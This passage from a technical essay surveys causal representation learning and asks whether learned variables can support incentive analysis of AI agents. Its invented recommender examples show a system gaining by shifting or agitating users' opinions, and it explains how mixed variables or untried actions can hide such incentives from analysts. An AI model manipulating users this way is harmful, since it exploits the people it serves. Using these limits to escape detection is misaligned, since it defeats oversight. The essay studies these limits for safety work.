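In simulations of 50 randomly generated systems with two hidden variables, von Kügelgen and colleagues fitted models with correct and incorrect graphs and intervention targets. Only the models with the correct graph and targets recovered the variables, and in most cases they also fitted new data best. But knowing which environments share a target is a strong requirement. Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025) prove in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* that, for interventions on single variables, it is equivalent to knowing the targets themselves, apart from their labels.

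Weaker conditions may be enough for an analyst who wants only the causal graph. In *Learning nonparametric latent causal graphs with unknown interventions*, Jiang and Aragam (2023) recover the graph of the hidden variables without knowing how many there are, using at most one unknown intervention on each hidden variable. They study measurement models, in which the observed variables measure the hidden ones, and assume no particular functional form.

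### Time, actions and less controlled changes

Separate experiments on every hidden variable are hard to run when one of the variables is a user's opinion, so researchers have looked for other sources of information, including time. Hyvärinen's annotated list of papers, *Publications*, describes time-contrastive learning, a 2016 method that provably recovers independent components after nonlinear mixing. It cuts a recording into segments and trains a classifier to tell which segment each data point came from. If the hidden components behave differently from one segment to the next, the classifier has to learn about the components to tell the segments apart.

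Independent components do not influence one another, so this method can't produce the arrows of an incentive diagram on its own. Li and colleagues describe later methods that let hidden variables depend on those at earlier moments. The arrows then run from earlier variables to later ones, which suits a recommender whose posts today affect opinions tomorrow.

An agent's record of its own actions could also help. Wu, von Kügelgen and Blei (2026), in *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations*, use data sets labelled with the hidden variables each action targeted. They assume linear mixing and a known causal graph, so their method estimates the variables but doesn't discover the arrows between them. They study how to estimate the variables from limited, noisy data, whereas identifiability theorems describe what could be determined with unlimited data.

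If each environment changes only one variable, the number of environments must grow in proportion to the number of variables. Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026), in *Beyond identifiability*, need fewer environments because their interventions target several unknown variables at once. For any two hidden variables, some environment must target the first but not the second, and another must do the reverse. Four environments are enough for six variables if each variable is targeted in a different pair of environments, and thirteen are enough for more than a thousand. The number of environments needed grows with the logarithm of the number of variables, and no method can improve on that rate, even when the variables are observed.

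The saving requires all the relationships to be linear and each intervention to hold its targets at a constant value. The method also needs an environment without interventions, and data at two levels of background noise whose ratio differs from variable to variable. Under these conditions, Lee and colleagues recover the graph, the intervention targets and the variables, up to labels and scale, and bound the errors for finite samples.

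Ng and colleagues need much less control. Their interventions may be soft, unknown and spread over several variables, and the mixing may be nonlinear. They assume that each hidden variable is a function of its causes plus Gaussian noise, and that the environments vary enough. Under these assumptions they recover the whole graph, but they recover each variable only up to mixing with its surrounding parents.

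Suppose an algorithm returns $M + P$ in place of $M$, where $P$ is a direct cause of $M$. Anything that depends on $M$ must then subtract $P$ to recover $M$, so it needs an arrow from $P$. If $P$ is a surrounding parent, that arrow already exists, so the graph can stay the same despite the mixing.

One of the method's conditions requires at least $2n + m + 1$ environments, where $n$ is the number of hidden variables and $m$ is the number of pairs of these variables that stay dependent once the values of all the others are known. Ten variables with fifteen such pairs would require at least 36 environments, and another condition raises the number further.

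Discrete hidden variables can be easier to recover. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (Zhang, Wang and Gu, 2026) studies yes-or-no variables, such as whether a student has mastered each of several skills. A single data set with no interventions is enough to recover these variables, apart from exceptional cases, if the links from them to the measurements are sparse. Only their labels remain ambiguous, because yes-or-no variables have no units to determine.

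Zhang and colleagues state that the hidden graph is identifiable as well, but their algorithm is guaranteed to recover only its Markov equivalence class, the set of graphs that imply the same independences among the variables. The direction of some edges may therefore remain unknown, and a path criterion depends on edge directions.

### What an incentive verdict needs

An analyst who wants to know whether a recommender gains by changing opinions may not need the complete causal model. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026) defines a causal target as identified if every model in the allowed class that produces the observed distribution yields the same answer for that target. The target could be a graph or a single effect, but it could also be an incentive verdict like this one.

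In *Concept Modulation Models*, Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe ambiguity as a set of transformations of the hidden variables that leave the observed data unchanged and keep the model within its assumptions. An incentive verdict is safe if it is the same after every transformation in the set. However, Yi and colleagues point out that models can agree on every observed condition and disagree on a new one, so the verdict is safe only for the conditions the data cover.

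Ni's main example, put in terms of a recommender, has three variables (posts, opinion and clicks) with linear relationships and Gaussian noise. In one possible structure, posts change opinion, which changes clicks. In another, opinion influences both the posts that the recommender chooses and the clicks. The two structures can produce exactly the same correlations, but only the first has a path from posts through opinion to clicks. These data alone therefore cannot settle whether the recommender has an incentive to change opinion.

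Relabelling and rescaling do no such damage. Suppose the algorithm returns $\hat{O} = \varphi(O)$ in place of opinion $O$, where $\varphi$ is one-to-one. The arrows stay the same, because $\hat{O}$ changes exactly when $O$ does. The function for clicks has to convert $\hat{O}$ back into $O$ and is otherwise unchanged. Under an alternative decision $d$, the learned variable would have the value $\varphi(O_d)$, and setting it to that value affects clicks exactly as setting opinion to $O_d$ does. Therefore

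$$U_{\hat{O}_d} = U_{O_d},$$

and both sides of the incentive formula keep their values. In the earlier example of political posts, the clicks fall from six to three whether the model codes calm and agitated as 0 and 1 or as 7 and −2.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues note that unknown units prevent exact predictions of an intervention's effects. For example, we can't look up which value of $\hat{O}$ means "calm". The incentive formula largely avoids this problem because it uses only values that the agent's own decisions would bring about, and the learned model can compute those in its own units.

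The utility is an exception. Suppose one post reliably gets four clicks, while another gets either none or ten with equal probability. The risky post is better on average, with five clicks. If an algorithm recovered the square root of clicks instead, the reliable post would score 2 and the risky one about 1.6, so the apparent best policy would change. The analyst therefore needs the utility in its true units or a linear rescaling of them. Engineers usually have this for a reward they wrote themselves, but they don't have it for a goal they are trying to infer.

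Relabelling also leaves the analyst with verdicts about unnamed nodes. A diagram might show that a recommender has an incentive on node 17 without anyone knowing that node 17 represents opinion. The verdict is correct, but someone still has to work out what the node represents before deciding whether to worry.

Some information about the strength of causal effects also survives. Von Kügelgen and colleagues measure the strength of an arrow by how much the joint distribution changes when an independent random copy of the cause replaces the real one as input to the effect. Relabelling and rescaling the variables leave this measure unchanged. It can show how strongly posts affect opinion, for example, but not how many clicks the recommender gains from that influence, which has to come from the incentive formula.

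### Verdicts on mixed variables

General mixing can change the verdict completely. Another invented recommender chooses $D = 0$ or $D = 1$. The decision sets the quality of its posts, $Q = D$, and shifts opinion as a side effect, $O = 2D$. Only quality earns clicks, so $U = Q$. The best decision is $D = 1$, which yields a utility of 1. Undoing the decision's effect on opinion leaves the utility at 1, so the recommender has no incentive on opinion. It does have an incentive on quality, because utility depends on it.

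Suppose an algorithm recovers $A = Q + O$ and $B = Q - O$ instead. These contain the same information as $Q$ and $O$, and the utility becomes $U = (A + B)/2$. Under $D = 1$, $A$ is 3 and $B$ is −1. Under $D = 0$, both are 0.

| Variable on which the effect is undone | Utility afterwards | Incentive? |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, $Q$ | 0 | Yes |
| Opinion, $O$ | 1 | No |
| Learned variable $A = Q + O$ | −0.5 | Yes |
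| Learned variable $B = Q - O$ | 1.5 | Yes |

Both learned variables carry an incentive, and an analyst could not tell that opinion doesn't matter to this recommender. The result for $B$ counts as an incentive even though the utility rises, because the definition requires only that the utility change.

The problem arises because setting $A$ to 0 while $B$ stays at −1 sets quality to −0.5 and opinion to 0.5, a combination that neither decision would produce. The formula is correct for $A$ and $B$, but it describes a change to quality and opinion together, and it doesn't show whether any real action could make that change.

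Recovering variables in blocks is safer but gives coarser answers. If quality and opinion form one block, undoing the recommender's effect on the block lowers the utility from 1 to 0. The recommender therefore has an incentive on the pair, but the analyst can't tell which variable is responsible. If no path runs from the decision through a block to the utility, then no path runs through any variable in the block, so a negative verdict from the path criterion is reliable.

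A block can get a positive verdict when neither of its members warrants one. If posts affected only opinion and clicks depended only on quality, a path would run through the block but not through either member. The exact formula can produce the opposite error, a negative verdict on a block even though undoing the effect on either member alone would change the utility. Let $Q = D$, $O = D$ and $U = Q - O + 3D$. The best decision is again 1, with a utility of 3. Undoing the effect on quality alone lowers the utility to 2, and undoing the effect on opinion alone raises it to 4, but undoing both leaves it at 3.

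Mixing with surrounding parents has a subtler effect. In another invented example, the decision determines how polarised a user's feed is, $P = D$. This polarisation determines the user's mood, $M = P$, and both affect clicks, $U = M + 3P$. The best decision, $D = 1$, gives a utility of 4. Undoing its effect on mood lowers utility by 1.

Here $P$ is a surrounding parent of $M$, because it also directly affects the only variable that $M$ affects. A method with the guarantee that Ng and colleagues prove could therefore return $M + P$ in place of $M$. In terms of this learned variable, the utility is $(M + P) + 2P$. The learned variable is 2 under $D = 1$ and 0 under $D = 0$, so undoing the decision's effect on it lowers the utility by 2. The path from the decision through the variable to the utility is still there, but the apparent size of the incentive has doubled.

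More generally, if the learned variable is $M + cP$, the loss from undoing the effect is $1 + c$. With $c = -1$ the loss is zero, because $M - P$ is 0 whichever decision the recommender makes, so the exact formula would miss the incentive. The graph would still show that an incentive is possible, provided the method had data from other environments where mood responded to the feed more or less strongly, because $M - P$ would vary with the feed there. An analyst should therefore trust the path criterion more than the exact formula after parent mixing, even though the formula is normally more precise.

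An even weaker recovery is enough for the path criterion. A path runs from the decision through a variable to the utility exactly when the decision is an ancestor of the variable and the variable is an ancestor of the utility. An analyst can therefore check the criterion using the ancestor relations that Squires and colleagues recover from soft interventions, even though these relations don't determine every arrow. The analyst must still know which nodes are the decision and the utility.

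A negative verdict on a node can be correct even when the node doesn't give a usable measurement of the variable behind it. If the algorithm has mixed opinion with its ancestors, the graph can correctly show that the recommender gains nothing by influencing opinion, while the node's readings still change with the posts. An engineer monitoring those readings for manipulation could raise an alarm when only the posts had changed.

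## What it means to intervene on a learned variable

An incentive verdict depends on what would happen if a variable took a different value, so changing the variable must have a definite effect. An algorithm can reliably compute a number from data even if changing that number would have no definite effect. The standard example is total cholesterol, which is easy to measure but has no single effect on the heart.

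### Two ways to raise total cholesterol

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, describe past experiments that tested the link between total cholesterol and heart disease by assigning patients to different diets. Some experiments found that raising total cholesterol reduced heart disease, and others found the opposite. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL. According to the consensus the paper cites, LDL raises the risk of heart disease and HDL lowers it, so two diets can raise the total equally and have opposite effects on that risk.

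*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) gives the example simple numbers. A patient's heart disease score is twice their LDL minus their HDL, plus noise, and the two kinds of cholesterol are independent and have equal variance. In observational data, patients whose total cholesterol is one unit higher have a score half a unit higher on average. A model with an arrow from total cholesterol to heart disease fits these data perfectly and predicts that raising the total by one unit will raise the score by half a unit.

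| Diet | Change in total | Predicted change in score | Actual change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises LDL by 1 | +1 | +0.5 | +2 |
| Raises HDL by 1 | +1 | +0.5 | −1 |
| Raises each by 0.5 | +1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

The same ambiguity affects incentive verdicts. In an invented case, a health app recommends diets, and its utility is the fall in a patient's score. Its best diet raises HDL by 1, for a utility of 1. To apply the incentive formula to total cholesterol, we have to undo the diet's effect on the total and see whether the utility changes. If we bring the total back down by lowering HDL, the utility falls to 0. If we lower LDL instead, it rises to 3. If we lower LDL by 1/3 and HDL by 2/3, it stays at 1, and the app seems to have no incentive on total cholesterol. A diagram with one node for the total doesn't specify which of these answers to use.

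### A test for high-level variables

Rubenstein and colleagues define when a high-level model, such as one containing total cholesterol, is consistent with a more detailed model of the same system. The definition uses two translations. One, $\tau$, turns each detailed state into a high-level state, for example by adding LDL and HDL. The other, $\omega$, matches every allowed intervention $i$ in the detailed model with an intervention $\omega(i)$ in the high-level one. The high-level model is an exact transformation of the detailed one if, for every allowed $i$,

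$$\tau\big(P_{\text{detailed}}^{do(i)}\big) = P_{\text{high-level}}^{do(\omega(i))}.$$

On the left, we intervene in the detailed model and then summarise the result. On the right, we translate the intervention and use the high-level model to predict the result directly. Both routes must give the same probabilities.

Suppose two detailed interventions both translate to "set total cholesterol to 200". The right side is then the same for both, so the left side must be too. Every allowed way of setting a high-level variable to a given value must therefore have the same high-level effects. Total cholesterol fails this test if the allowed interventions include separate changes to LDL and HDL.

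The definition also requires every high-level intervention to correspond to at least one detailed intervention, so that the high-level model includes only changes that someone could carry out. The translation must also preserve order, which means that if one detailed intervention adds further changes to another, the same must hold for their high-level counterparts. Otherwise, a second step that only adds to the first in the detailed model could contradict it in the high-level model.

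Some sums and averages do pass. Suppose many causes affect many outcomes linearly, and a modeller replaces each group with its average. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that this is an exact transformation if every cause has the same total effect on the outcomes. LDL and HDL have total effects of 2 and −1, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

The result about averages also assumes that the allowed interventions set all the causes at once, all the outcomes at once, or both. If an intervention set only one cause, the average would still vary with the others, so the intervention wouldn't correspond to fixing the average at any value. Rubenstein and colleagues warn that none of their examples would be exact if they allowed more interventions.

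### Stricter versions of the test

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, argue that exact transformations are too easy to find. If the only allowed intervention is to do nothing, and the noise terms never vary, two unrelated models can be exact transformations of each other. Beckers and Halpern therefore require the models to agree for every probability distribution over the noise.

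In Beckers and Halpern's definition of an abstraction, the translation of states determines the translation of interventions, so modellers can't choose it freely. In one of their examples, $X_2$ copies $X_1$ in one model, while the two variables are independent in another. With a free choice of translation, these models count as versions of each other if the only interventions set $X_1$ in the first model and set both variables to the same value in the second. The definition also requires every high-level state to come from some detailed state, so the high-level model can't contain possibilities that the detailed one lacks.

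An abstraction is strong if it covers every possible intervention on the high-level variables. A strong abstraction is constructive if each high-level variable summarises its own separate group of detailed variables. Beckers and Halpern expect constructive abstractions to be the most useful in practice.

One of their examples shows that variables computed from pixels can't always be set independently. In a grid of 100 by 100 black and white pixels, one variable counts the black pixels in the upper half and another counts those in the left half. Each count can be anything from 0 to 5,000, but the two halves share a quarter of the grid, so the counts can't differ by more than 2,500. If the upper count is 5,000, the left count must be at least 2,500. The pair can form an abstraction if interventions set both counts together, but not a strong one, because setting one count can restrict the other.

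Learned variables could easily overlap in this way, since an algorithm may compute several of them from the same pixels or logs. Such overlap is a problem for the incentive formula, which changes one variable and lets everything else run as usual.

### Actions in the world and interventions in a model

These tests compare a model with a more detailed one, so they are only as good as the detailed model. Rubenstein and colleagues accept this, writing "It's turtles all the way down!" Even a model with separate variables for LDL and HDL is incomplete. *Causal Models with Constraints* (2023) points out that total cholesterol also includes a third kind, VLDL, which physicians infer from other measurements.

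Jørgensen and colleagues object that this leads to an infinite regress. To know what counts as setting total cholesterol, we need to know what counts as setting LDL, and for that we would presumably need an even more detailed model. They allow an exception for artificial neural networks, because engineers build the causal structure themselves and can set the activation of each neuron directly. They think most systems have no level at which variables can be set this way.

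They therefore compare models with the world instead. Their framework separates an action, which is something a person or machine does, from an intervention, which is an operation in a causal model. Each action produces a distribution over low-level data, and therefore over any variables computed from those data. An interpretation is a rule for deciding which actions count as which interventions. It supplies the well-defined way to set each variable that Everitt requires.

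A model has interventional validity under an interpretation if its predictions are right whenever an action counts as one of its interventions. In symbols, if action $a$ counts as intervention $d$, then

$$P^{a}(Z) = P_{\text{model}}^{do(d)}(Z),$$

where $Z$ stands for all the variables in the model, the left side is what happens after the action, and the right side is what the model predicts.

The obvious interpretation makes this condition empty. Jørgensen and colleagues illustrate this with a dialogue about two correlated quantities, $A$ and $B$. Sofia believes that $A$ causes $B$, so she predicts that setting $B$ to 5 will leave the distribution of $A$ unchanged. Omar does something that makes $B$ equal to 5, but $A$ also changes. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on $A$ too. Omar keeps trying until $A$ doesn't change, and Sofia concludes that she was right.

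Sofia counts an action as an intervention on $B$ only if everything else behaves as her model predicts. Someone who believed that $B$ causes $A$ could use the same rule to dismiss Omar's last attempt as an intervention on both. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that under this circular reading, every causal model that fits the observational data is interventionally valid, so no experiment can refute any of them. This includes the model in which total cholesterol causes heart disease, because a diet that raises LDL counts as an intervention on both total cholesterol and the heart.

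### Why the circular reading is hard to avoid

Jørgensen and colleagues list four conditions that seem reasonable for any interpretation:

- If an action has exactly the results that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
- An action never counts as two interventions with different predicted results.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions the modeller has listed.
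- An action that creates dependencies between variables that the graph rules out doesn't count as an intervention.

They prove that only the circular reading meets all four conditions, apart from actions that don't change the variables' distribution. Suppose an action counts as intervention $d$. By the last condition, its results are compatible with the graph, so some intervention $b$ in the model predicts exactly those results, even if $b$ has to change every variable. If we add $b$ to the list, the action counts as $b$, because it has the results predicted for $b$, and it still counts as $d$, because adding to the list makes no difference. But an action can't count as two interventions with different predicted results, so $d$ must predict the same results as $b$. The action therefore counted as $d$ only because the prediction for $d$ was correct.

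A causal model can still be testable under the theorem, but only if the modeller gives up at least one of the conditions. Jørgensen and colleagues think that scientists do this implicitly, through experimental protocols and shared conventions about how to carry out an intervention. They doubt that such conventions exist for learned variables. They make the same point about making a language model more honest. Developers might use human feedback or a written set of principles, and there is no agreed way to tell whether these count as the same intervention.

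### Readings that let a model fail

One alternative drops the first condition and counts only perfect interventions, which cut a variable off from its causes. The other variables must still depend on their own causes, or keep their usual distribution if they have no causes. Under this definition, a diet that raises LDL by 1 counts as an intervention on total cholesterol. The model predicts that the heart disease score will rise by 0.5, but it rises by 2, so the model is wrong. An experimenter could discover the error without knowing that LDL and HDL exist.

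This reading can also lead us to reject a model that contains an accurate description of every action. Suppose an action cuts one variable off from its causes and also changes how a second variable responds to its causes. The model may contain an intervention that does both, but under this reading we ignore the second change and attribute all the action's effects to the first. Jørgensen and colleagues note that such actions may be difficult to rule out.

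Another alternative drops the second condition, so an action counts as an intervention on a variable if it gives that variable the specified behaviour and this differs from its usual behaviour, whatever else the action changes. If every possible action changes just one variable in the model, a model that describes them all accurately is valid. But few actions outside a laboratory change only one thing. An action that changes two variables also counts as an intervention on each of them alone, and the model's prediction for at least one of those interventions may be wrong.

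Under this reading, total cholesterol and heart disease have no valid causal model if the model has to cover interventions on both. A model with an arrow from cholesterol to heart disease fails as before. A model with the reverse arrow predicts that raising the heart disease score by 1 will raise total cholesterol by a sixth, but a diet that raises LDL by a half raises the score by 1 and total cholesterol by a half.

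### Going left

Jørgensen and colleagues also consider counting only the simplest action that would carry out an intervention. Their example is a study of how smoking for a week affects the heart. If participants also took up vigorous exercise to compensate, we wouldn't want to count their behaviour as an intervention on smoking alone. However, it is difficult to decide what makes an action simple.

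Their example has six positions, with 1, 2 and 3 on the left and 4, 5 and 6 on the right. Positions 1, 3 and 5 give a reward of +1, and the others give −1. In the observational data, a figure picks one of the six at random. A modeller records only the side and the reward, and draws an arrow from side to reward. Two of the three positions on the left give +1, so the model predicts that going left gives +1 with probability 2/3.

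Someone who goes straight to position 1 has gone left, but gets the positive reward with certainty. If this counts as the intervention "go left", the model is invalid. Jørgensen and colleagues then try two measures of simplicity:

- If less specific actions are simpler, the simplest way to go left is to pick one of the three left positions at random. The prediction of 2/3 is then correct.
- If actions that take fewer steps are simpler, the simplest way to go left is to go to position 2, which is the nearest. The reward is then always −1, so the prediction is wrong.

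The variables, the data and the model are the same in both cases. Only the rule for counting actions has changed.

The example also bears on incentives if we treat the figure as an agent that chooses its position and whose utility is the reward. This agent can get the full reward as easily at position 5, on the right, as at position 1 or 3, on the left. In a detailed diagram with position as the decision, the side has no effect of its own on the reward, so the agent has no incentive to control it. In the modeller's diagram, the agent seems to have such an incentive because the average reward is 1/3 on the left and −1/3 on the right. That conclusion applies to an agent that picks at random within a side, which an agent seeking reward wouldn't do.

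### What follows for learned variables

Identifiability doesn't guarantee interventional validity. Jørgensen and colleagues show this with two hidden variables, where $A$ causes $B$. Without any action, both have a mean of 0. An analyst has data from three settings: no action, an action that raises the mean of $A$ to 1, and an action that removes $A$'s effect on $B$ and raises the mean of $B$ to 1. If the mixing is linear, Squires and colleagues' theorem for perfect interventions lets the analyst recover both variables up to order and scale.

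Another action, absent from the analyst's data, raises the means of both $A$ and $B$ to 1. It gives $A$ the same distribution as the intervention on $A$ does, so it counts as that intervention under both the perfect-only and the single-variable readings. The recovered model predicts that the mean of $B$ will be 0.5, but it is 1, even though the analyst recovered the right variables and the right arrow. Guaranteeing correct predictions would require an assumption about all the actions that anyone could take, not just those in the data.

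Identifiability is more useful with such an assumption. Jørgensen and colleagues show that if every possible action changes only one hidden variable, relabelling and rescaling preserve validity under the single-variable reading. They also question whether unknown units prevent exact predictions. An analyst can treat "set the learned variable to 3" as any action after which the learned variable equals 3, and can test the prediction without knowing the original units.

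They also conclude that a system has no unique causal representation. They call a set of variables a causal representation if some model of those variables is valid, given an interpretation and a list of interventions. Several sets can qualify, including useless ones. For example, a variable that is always 0 qualifies because a model that always predicts 0 is never wrong.

A coarse set of variables can qualify when a detailed one doesn't. Suppose $X_3$ is the sum of $X_1$, $X_2$ and some noise, and the available actions fix $X_1$, $X_2$ or both. Under the single-variable reading, an action that fixes both also counts as fixing $X_1$ alone, so the detailed model wrongly predicts that $X_2$ will keep varying. A model with only $X_1 + X_2$ and $X_3$ avoids this error because it doesn't predict $X_2$ separately, and it is valid for every intervention on its variables. The sum works here, unlike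 total cholesterol, because $X_1$ and $X_2$ have the same effect on $X_3$.

This valid coarse model is not an abstraction by Beckers and Halpern's definition. An abstraction can also be invalid, as when the available actions set a number to 1, 2, 3 or 4 and a modeller describes the number with two yes-or-no digits. The two-digit model is an abstraction, but its digits are independent, so it predicts that setting one leaves the other random, when every available action fixes both. An analyst who only checked whether a learned model agreed with a more detailed one could therefore accept a model that mispredicts real actions.

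An analyst of incentives therefore needs variables whose model correctly predicts the effects of the agent's possible actions. Several sets of variables may do this, so recovering "the" hidden variables is not quite the right goal. Jørgensen and colleagues leave open how to choose among these sets. The same question arises more generally from the philosophical arguments against a single correct division of the world.

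### Starting from what the agent can do

Cohen (2022), in *Towards a Grounded Theory of Causation for Embodied AI*, starts from the agent's actions and asks which of them behave like interventions. An action in this framework is a transformation that maps the state of the world before the agent carries out some behaviour to the state after it. A process then runs without interference and produces an outcome.

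Cohen's main example is a robot arm with a camera and a set of dominoes. The robot can place or remove a domino, put a barrier between two of them, or choose which one to push and in which direction. The process is to push the chosen domino, wait for everything to fall, and record the result.

The robot's model describes the dominoes in less detail than the world does. Let $x(s)$ be the model's description of the real state $s$. The model is accurate if, for every action $a$ and state $s$,

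$$x\big(\text{real}_a(s)\big) = \text{model}_a\big(x(s)\big).$$

This means that taking the action and then describing the result gives the same answer as describing the state and then applying the action in the model. A similar equation must hold for the process of falling. Cohen's equations resemble the test for exact transformations, but their left side refers to something the robot physically does.

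Suppose domino 5 stands directly after domino 4 in a line. The robot can then predict whether domino 5 will fall from whether domino 4 falls. This rule still works if the robot removes domino 2 or puts a barrier further along, but it fails if the robot puts a barrier between 4 and 5. For Cohen, a mechanism is a predictive rule that still works under many other actions. An action is a surgical intervention if it breaks exactly one mechanism and replaces it with a new one.

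A robot could look for signs of such interventions in its own experience. When Cohen translates an ordinary structural causal model into this framework, interventions on different variables give the same result in either order, and a later intervention on a variable overwrites an earlier one. A single graph may not be enough, because the arrows between the dominoes reverse if the robot pushes the last one backwards instead of the first one forwards.

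Cohen says this approach completely removes the ambiguity about total cholesterol. An action is a particular change to the state of the body, so "raise total cholesterol" doesn't describe an action until someone specifies how. However, the framework refers to the full underlying state, which Cohen admits is impractical for most scientific uses. It also provides definitions but no algorithm for finding variables.

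Another difficulty is that the formula for incentive analysis relies on interventions the agent can't perform, such as giving a user who sees political posts the opinion that apolitical ones would have produced. Cohen allows for "virtual" actions of this kind, as when people ask what would happen to the tides without the moon, but says it is unclear which ones to admit. One suggestion in the paper is to admit only physically possible ones.

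### Actions that nobody has tried

Designers want to analyze an agent's incentives before deployment, but the agent may later find actions they never considered. Exact transformations and abstractions offer no guarantee about actions outside the list of allowed interventions. In an example from Beckers and Halpern, a campaign shows advertisements to 99 voters, and a high-level model records only the vote totals of three groups. This model is consistent with the detailed one if the campaign can change only which advertisements run. If an agent could decide one particular voter's vote, that action would have no clear counterpart among the interventions on group totals.

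In Jørgensen and colleagues' framework, whether a new action can refute the model depends on how "intervention" is interpreted. Under the circular reading, a new action can never refute the model, but the analyst also can't say which intervention it was until its results are known. Under the perfect-only and single-variable readings, a new action can show that a previously successful model is invalid. If only the simplest actions count as interventions, the new action may be too elaborate to count, in which case the model isn't refuted but predicts nothing about that action. This is bad for safety because a capable agent has good reason to prefer an elaborate action that works better. In Cohen's framework, each new action is a new transformation, and the model is accurate only if the equation holds for that transformation too.

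A finding of no incentive can also be wrong once new actions are available. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user's clicks equal 5 plus their anger minus their anxiety, and that every post in the training data raises anger and anxiety by equal amounts. An algorithm learns a single variable, agitation, equal to the sum of the two. Agitation varies in the data while clicks stay at 5, so the learned diagram has no arrow from agitation to clicks. By the path criterion, the recommender has no incentive to agitate users.

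The recommender then finds posts that raise anger by 2 and leave anxiety unchanged. Agitation rises by 2, as it did after many earlier posts, but clicks rise to 7. The recommender now gains by agitating users in this way, so the learned diagram was valid only for the old posts.

A designer can limit this risk by restricting the recommender to a fixed catalogue of posts and testing the learned diagram on all of them. If the recommender writes its own posts, the designer has to assume that new posts will affect users through the learned variables the same way the old ones did.

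## Tests on a real system, and assumptions that open-ended environments break

Researchers mostly test methods for recovering hidden variables on synthetic data generated to fit the methods' assumptions, which is a lenient test. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) instead tested three methods on a physical device, and none consistently recovered the hidden variables.

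### A light tunnel with five known inputs

The device is a long chamber with a lamp at one end, several light sensors, and a camera behind two rotating polarising filters. A computer sets five inputs: the brightness of the lamp's red, green and blue lights, and the angle of each filter. An algorithm has to recover these inputs from the images and sensor readings. The experimenters know the inputs, so they can score the result.

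Over most of the image, pixel brightness rises roughly in proportion to the lamp settings. The filters let through the most light when their angles match and the least when they are at right angles. Reflections from the filter frames form a halo that reveals each filter's angle separately, so different inputs always give different images.

To confirm that the images contain the necessary information, Gamella and colleagues trained a small neural network on 5,000 images labelled with the true inputs. On new images, its predictions accounted for 98% of the variation in the inputs in one data set and 91% in another. They also built a noise-free simulation of the tunnel. In the real tunnel, the lamp flickers 2,000 times a second and the sensors add errors, so researchers can use the simulation to help determine whether noise caused a failure.

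The first method, contrastive learning, compares an environment without interventions with five others, each of which shifts the average of one input. Its correlation score pairs each learned variable with a true input and averages the strength of the correlations. The second, CITRIS, learns from a sequence of 100,000 measurements and from labels showing which input, if any, the experimenters changed at each step. Its score is $R^2$, the share of the variation in an input that the learned variables predict.

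| Measure | Perfect score | Real tunnel | Simulated copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive: correlation with true inputs | 1 | 0.285 | 0.891 |
| Contrastive: errors in the causal graph | 0 | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| CITRIS: average $R^2$ for the right input | 1 | 0.092 | 0.120 |
| CITRIS: highest $R^2$ for a wrong input | 0 | 0.620 | 0.636 |

The contrastive method did fairly well on the copy but badly on the real images, where five runs with different random starting points produced very different graphs. Gamella and colleagues attribute this to noise, because the main difference between the copy and the tunnel is that the copy has none. They tried 54 combinations of settings on this method, and the average number of graph errors never fell below 6. They also helped the method by keeping only as many arrows as the true graph contains, a number an analyst wouldn't know.

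Even the copy's graph score of 2.0 is a concern for incentive analysis. A reversed arrow counts as two errors, so this score can mean a single reversed arrow, which may be enough to change the analysis's conclusion about an incentive. In a related example in an appendix, Everitt and colleagues compare two diagrams of the same situation. Both are acceptable under a weaker notion of causality, but only the diagram with the full causal structure gives the right incentives.

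CITRIS did about as badly on the copy as on the tunnel, so noise can't be the main reason for its poor results. The variables it assigned to an input typically predicted that input poorly, and some predicted a different input much better. The original procedure includes a step that uses the true inputs to choose between trained models. Gamella and colleagues left it out because an analyst with a real problem wouldn't have those inputs.

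The third method, multiview learning, extracts what different kinds of measurement have in common. The images depend on all five inputs, while the lamp's electric current and the first two light sensors depend only on the three colours. The method recovered the colours as a group from these two sources. It failed when Gamella and colleagues paired the images with a sensor that reads a filter's angle almost directly. The network that processed the images didn't learn the angle, although the same network predicted it with an $R^2$ of 0.993 when trained with labels.

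Gamella and colleagues caution that their experiment tests assumptions about the mixing function and not about the hidden causal model, because a computer generated the causal relationships among the inputs. A method that passed could still fail on other systems. They also can't rule out that the multiview method and CITRIS failed because of network design or too little data. They favoured methods with public code. After discussions with Francesco Locatello, a co-author of the multiview method, they corrected a statement about $R^2$ and clarified that different inputs give different images.

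### What the scores measure

The usual scores can mislead when hidden variables cause one another. In *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, Yao, Huang, Locatello and colleagues (2025) explain that a learned variable containing only a cause will also predict its effect. In their simulation, a learned variable that captured one hidden variable almost perfectly also predicted two others, with $R^2$ values of 0.75 and 0.80. When they deliberately mixed those two into it, it still predicted its intended target with an $R^2$ of 0.94. They also show that a learned graph can have no errors even when its nodes are mixtures of hidden variables.

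Their alternative checks whether a learned variable still depends on a particular hidden variable once all the other hidden variables are known. The score is the number of results that differ from what the theory guarantees. It averaged 0.12 for the clean variable and 2.00 for the mixed one, and higher scores were associated with larger errors in an estimated causal effect.

Yao and colleagues then tried the score on videos of ants, using 2,400 models trained to recognise grooming. Among the models with over 80% accuracy, those with a perfect score gave less biased estimates of how exposure to a pathogen affects grooming. The score is a better basis for incentive analysis than correlation, because it detects the mixing that can change a verdict. But computing it requires samples of the true variables. These were available for the ants because people had labelled grooming in the videos, but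 people can't label a variable they haven't thought of.

### Later benchmarks

*CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) contains 24 realistic simulated scenes, including balls on slopes, robots handling objects and city traffic. On three image scenes, the best of four methods had an average correlation of 0.58 with the true variables, compared with 0.99 for a network trained on labels. On two video scenes, none of five methods did better than about 0.25.

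The methods did much better at recovering variables in groups. By this measure, three of the four image methods had an average $R^2$ of at least 0.84. If that held for a recommender, an analyst might be able to reach a verdict on quality and opinion together, but not on opinion alone.

Chen and colleagues chose scenes that don't satisfy all the methods' assumptions, so the low scores don't contradict the theorems. But the scores are some evidence that the methods will also do poorly when an analyst can't ensure the assumptions hold.

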